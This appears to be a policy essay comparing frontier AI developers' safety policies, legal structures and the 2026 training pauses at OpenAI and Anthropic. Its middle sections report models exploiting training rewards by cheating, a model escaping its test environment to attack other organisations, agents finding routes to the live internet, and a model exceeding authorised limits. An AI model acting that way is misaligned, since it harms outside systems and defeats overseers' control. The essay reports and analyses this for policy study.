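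Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while rivals were "blazing ahead". The new version says that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, and listed the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs.

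Critics objected that a promise to pause is useful only if a developer keeps it under competition, since that is when it has much to lose by pausing. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR also said in Time that he worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

The race models partly support Anthropic's argument, because one developer of three achieves little by slowing down alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic could also still pause when it is well ahead, which is when restraint does the most good in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and its rivals made no new promise in return for the one it gave up.

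Anthropic has accepted other costs. In the same week as the new policy, it refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, risking a contract worth up to $200 million. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* notes that in April the company said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability. These decisions restricted who could use Claude and for what, but did not slow Anthropic's work on its next model.

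Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so. Mowshowitz is more sceptical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term.

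### The same promises at Google and Meta

Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks without granting one, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. If a developer's legal form strongly affected its safety rules, Google's rules should look clearly weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

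| Developer | Legal form | Rule on dangerous models | What if rivals don't follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Part of a listed company | Extra safeguards at set capability levels | Google may not apply the rules in full |
| Meta (February 2025) | Listed company | Stop development if a critical risk can't be reduced | No exception stated |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Non-profit control | Extra safeguards at set capability levels | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
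| Anthropic (February 2026) | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Possible delay | A delay depends on being ahead |

Three of the four developers tie their caution to what competitors do, regardless of legal form. Meta, a conventional company, used the firmest wording, though it defined critical risk narrowly and had not built a model close to that level. Companies also write their own safety rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its rules while its models were approaching the highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

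In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a safety index in which a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The two developers with a public purpose scored highest, but Google and Meta, which have the same legal form, were further apart than Google and OpenAI. The index gives credit for disclosure, so it partly measures how much a company publishes.

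xAI is an awkward case for believers in legal form. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. A duty that the owners can remove within 14 months is unlikely to reassure a rival.

### Developers with nothing to sell

A few developers do without investors altogether, but on a much smaller scale.

| Developer | Who pays | Known resources | Aim |
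|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, Canada | Donors | About $30 million at its launch in June 2025 | AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | 20 million Swiss francs and over 10 million chip-hours for the wider programme | A fully open model in many languages |
| Open models for science, US | National Science Foundation ($75 million), Nvidia ($77 million) | $152 million over five years | Open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |

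By comparison, The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months under its existing computing and infrastructure contracts. LawZero's starting budget would cover less than four hours of those payments, which average about $8 million an hour.

The largest Apertus model, which came out in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six operations per parameter per token:

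6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 80 times as much, for Grok 4, which xAI had released two months earlier. The race models imply that developers this far behind have no effect on the leaders' pace.

They could still influence how safe the leaders' models are. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, wants to build a system that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Companies could use it to check their AI agents. It might not need to be as capable as the agents it checks, although nobody has shown this yet with frontier systems. Researchers can inspect all of Apertus's training data and methods, which helps with questions that don't require the strongest systems.

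The largest recent public programme in the United States, the Genesis Mission, aims for speed. President Trump set it up by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science, using the national laboratories' supercomputers. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This example supports the earlier point that a public developer's pace depends on what the government wants from it.

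### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted some of their work for safety reasons. Most of the interruptions involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Date | Company | What stopped | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and other faults |
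| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, might be a very capable hacker |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | The riskier training tasks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
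| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale in early September. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figures.

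The problem in September was a configuration error, which OpenAI said it had contained. It then had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found ways onto the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these faults and resumed training on 1 October. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

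Anthropic's April freeze is the most interesting case because it came before any public embarrassment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that engineers were producing training tasks faster than the company could vet them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could win by cheating. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures must also have served Anthropic's own interests, since a model learns little useful from a broken task and better security protects the company's models from theft.

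Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks to find out how they could affect its behaviour. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The company's ordinary models behaved less badly in the same simulations. Anthropic seeks profit, but it carried out and published this useful safety research.

Anthropic's statements during the summer were less impressive. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. By September, it conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was.

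OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days. Amodei has written that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That delay would be 15 to 30 times as long as OpenAI's pauses combined. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses came too close together to show whether one developer's restraint makes another slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) concluded of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

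### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, over 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that the US government should build the capacity to slow it through international agreement. Some signatories own shares that could lose value if governments acted on the letter.

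On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom" and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

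Anthropic committed only to having the evaluators, who don't slow development themselves but would make a later agreement easier to check. Amodei says some forms of coordination face legal obstacles, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The proposal is therefore for a common rule, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus.

Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply was a full endorsement. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, pacing would reduce misuse by customers but do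 little about accidents inside the laboratories, where many of this summer's incidents began.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, dissented on 15 September, implying that the industry had no need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta, a conventional company, had thus postponed a release on its own even though it opposed a general slowdown.

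OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on 29 September, and conventional companies such as Google and Meta accepted the same terms. This is unsurprising because the accord has no penalties. It asks each company to have safety controls, audits and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord.

In November, Amodei went further and called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. By then, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Their independence is open to dispute, because Mills found concern about some evaluators' close ties to the industry and about the investors and funders they share with it.

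### What a stock-market listing changes

On 1 June, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic told the market regulator that it planned to sell shares, and it listed on 19 November. Its value briefly passed $2 trillion that day and closed at about $1.8 trillion, counting all promised shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called it the first listed frontier AI company, but Google's and Meta's shares have traded for years, so this is true only among companies whose main business is AI. OpenAI may list in 2027.

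New shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so the more serious pressure may come from contracts. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic must pay for $252 billion of cloud computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses it. The company could use that computing for customers or safety research instead of capability research, but it would have to keep earning money to meet its commitments, even if its directors wanted to put humanity first.

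Some of Anthropic's shareholders also profit when it buys more computing. The investors who bought a further $26 billion of shares privately alongside the listing included Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell chips or cloud services. Google's parent owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon about 11%, mostly without voting rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Google's stake could weaken the race slightly, because Google would share in the gains if Anthropic beat it.

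### Why did they pause?

Of the five leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and they are also the only two known to have paused training. This is weak evidence that legal form mattered, because if two of the five had paused for unrelated reasons, there would be a one in ten chance that they were these two. Other things the two companies have in common could also explain the pauses. AI is almost the entire business of both, and both had just admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

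Founders' views explain some differences better than legal form does. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Anthropic's founders have similar control of their company, but the two companies have taken opposite positions on a slowdown. Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity. Each would keep a fifth of a stake worth around $20 billion, so money almost certainly still matters to them, but they may care more about what the company does. Staff opinion probably influences both companies in the same direction, because researchers with scarce skills can leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

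Self-interest is enough to explain most of what happened in August and September. A company whose agents attack strangers' computers risks lawsuits, prosecution and the loss of business customers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want to buy controllable models. As with the nuclear reactors, these failures were visible and expensive for the operator, so a purely profit-seeking owner should have paused too.

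Government pressure is a less convincing explanation for slowing down, because Trump opposed doing so. But officials had shown that they could shut a company out of its market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A company that can be given such an order has good reason to show that its models are under control.

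Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the view, mentioned in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that Amodei's first essay was marketing before the listing. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which suggests that the company expected investors to prefer less talk of restraint. That is also a reason to worry about how Anthropic might behave when restraint becomes expensive.

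These explanations could all be true, and five companies are too few to test them separately. A clearer test would be how a company responds to a danger that customers and courts can't see, when stopping would mean losing its lead. Another test will come when Anthropic's founders leave. Their special share will eventually disappear, and the board will then divide into three groups whose terms end in different years, which makes a quick takeover harder, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explained. The trust, which has never publicly overruled the founders, would then have to restrain the company without them.
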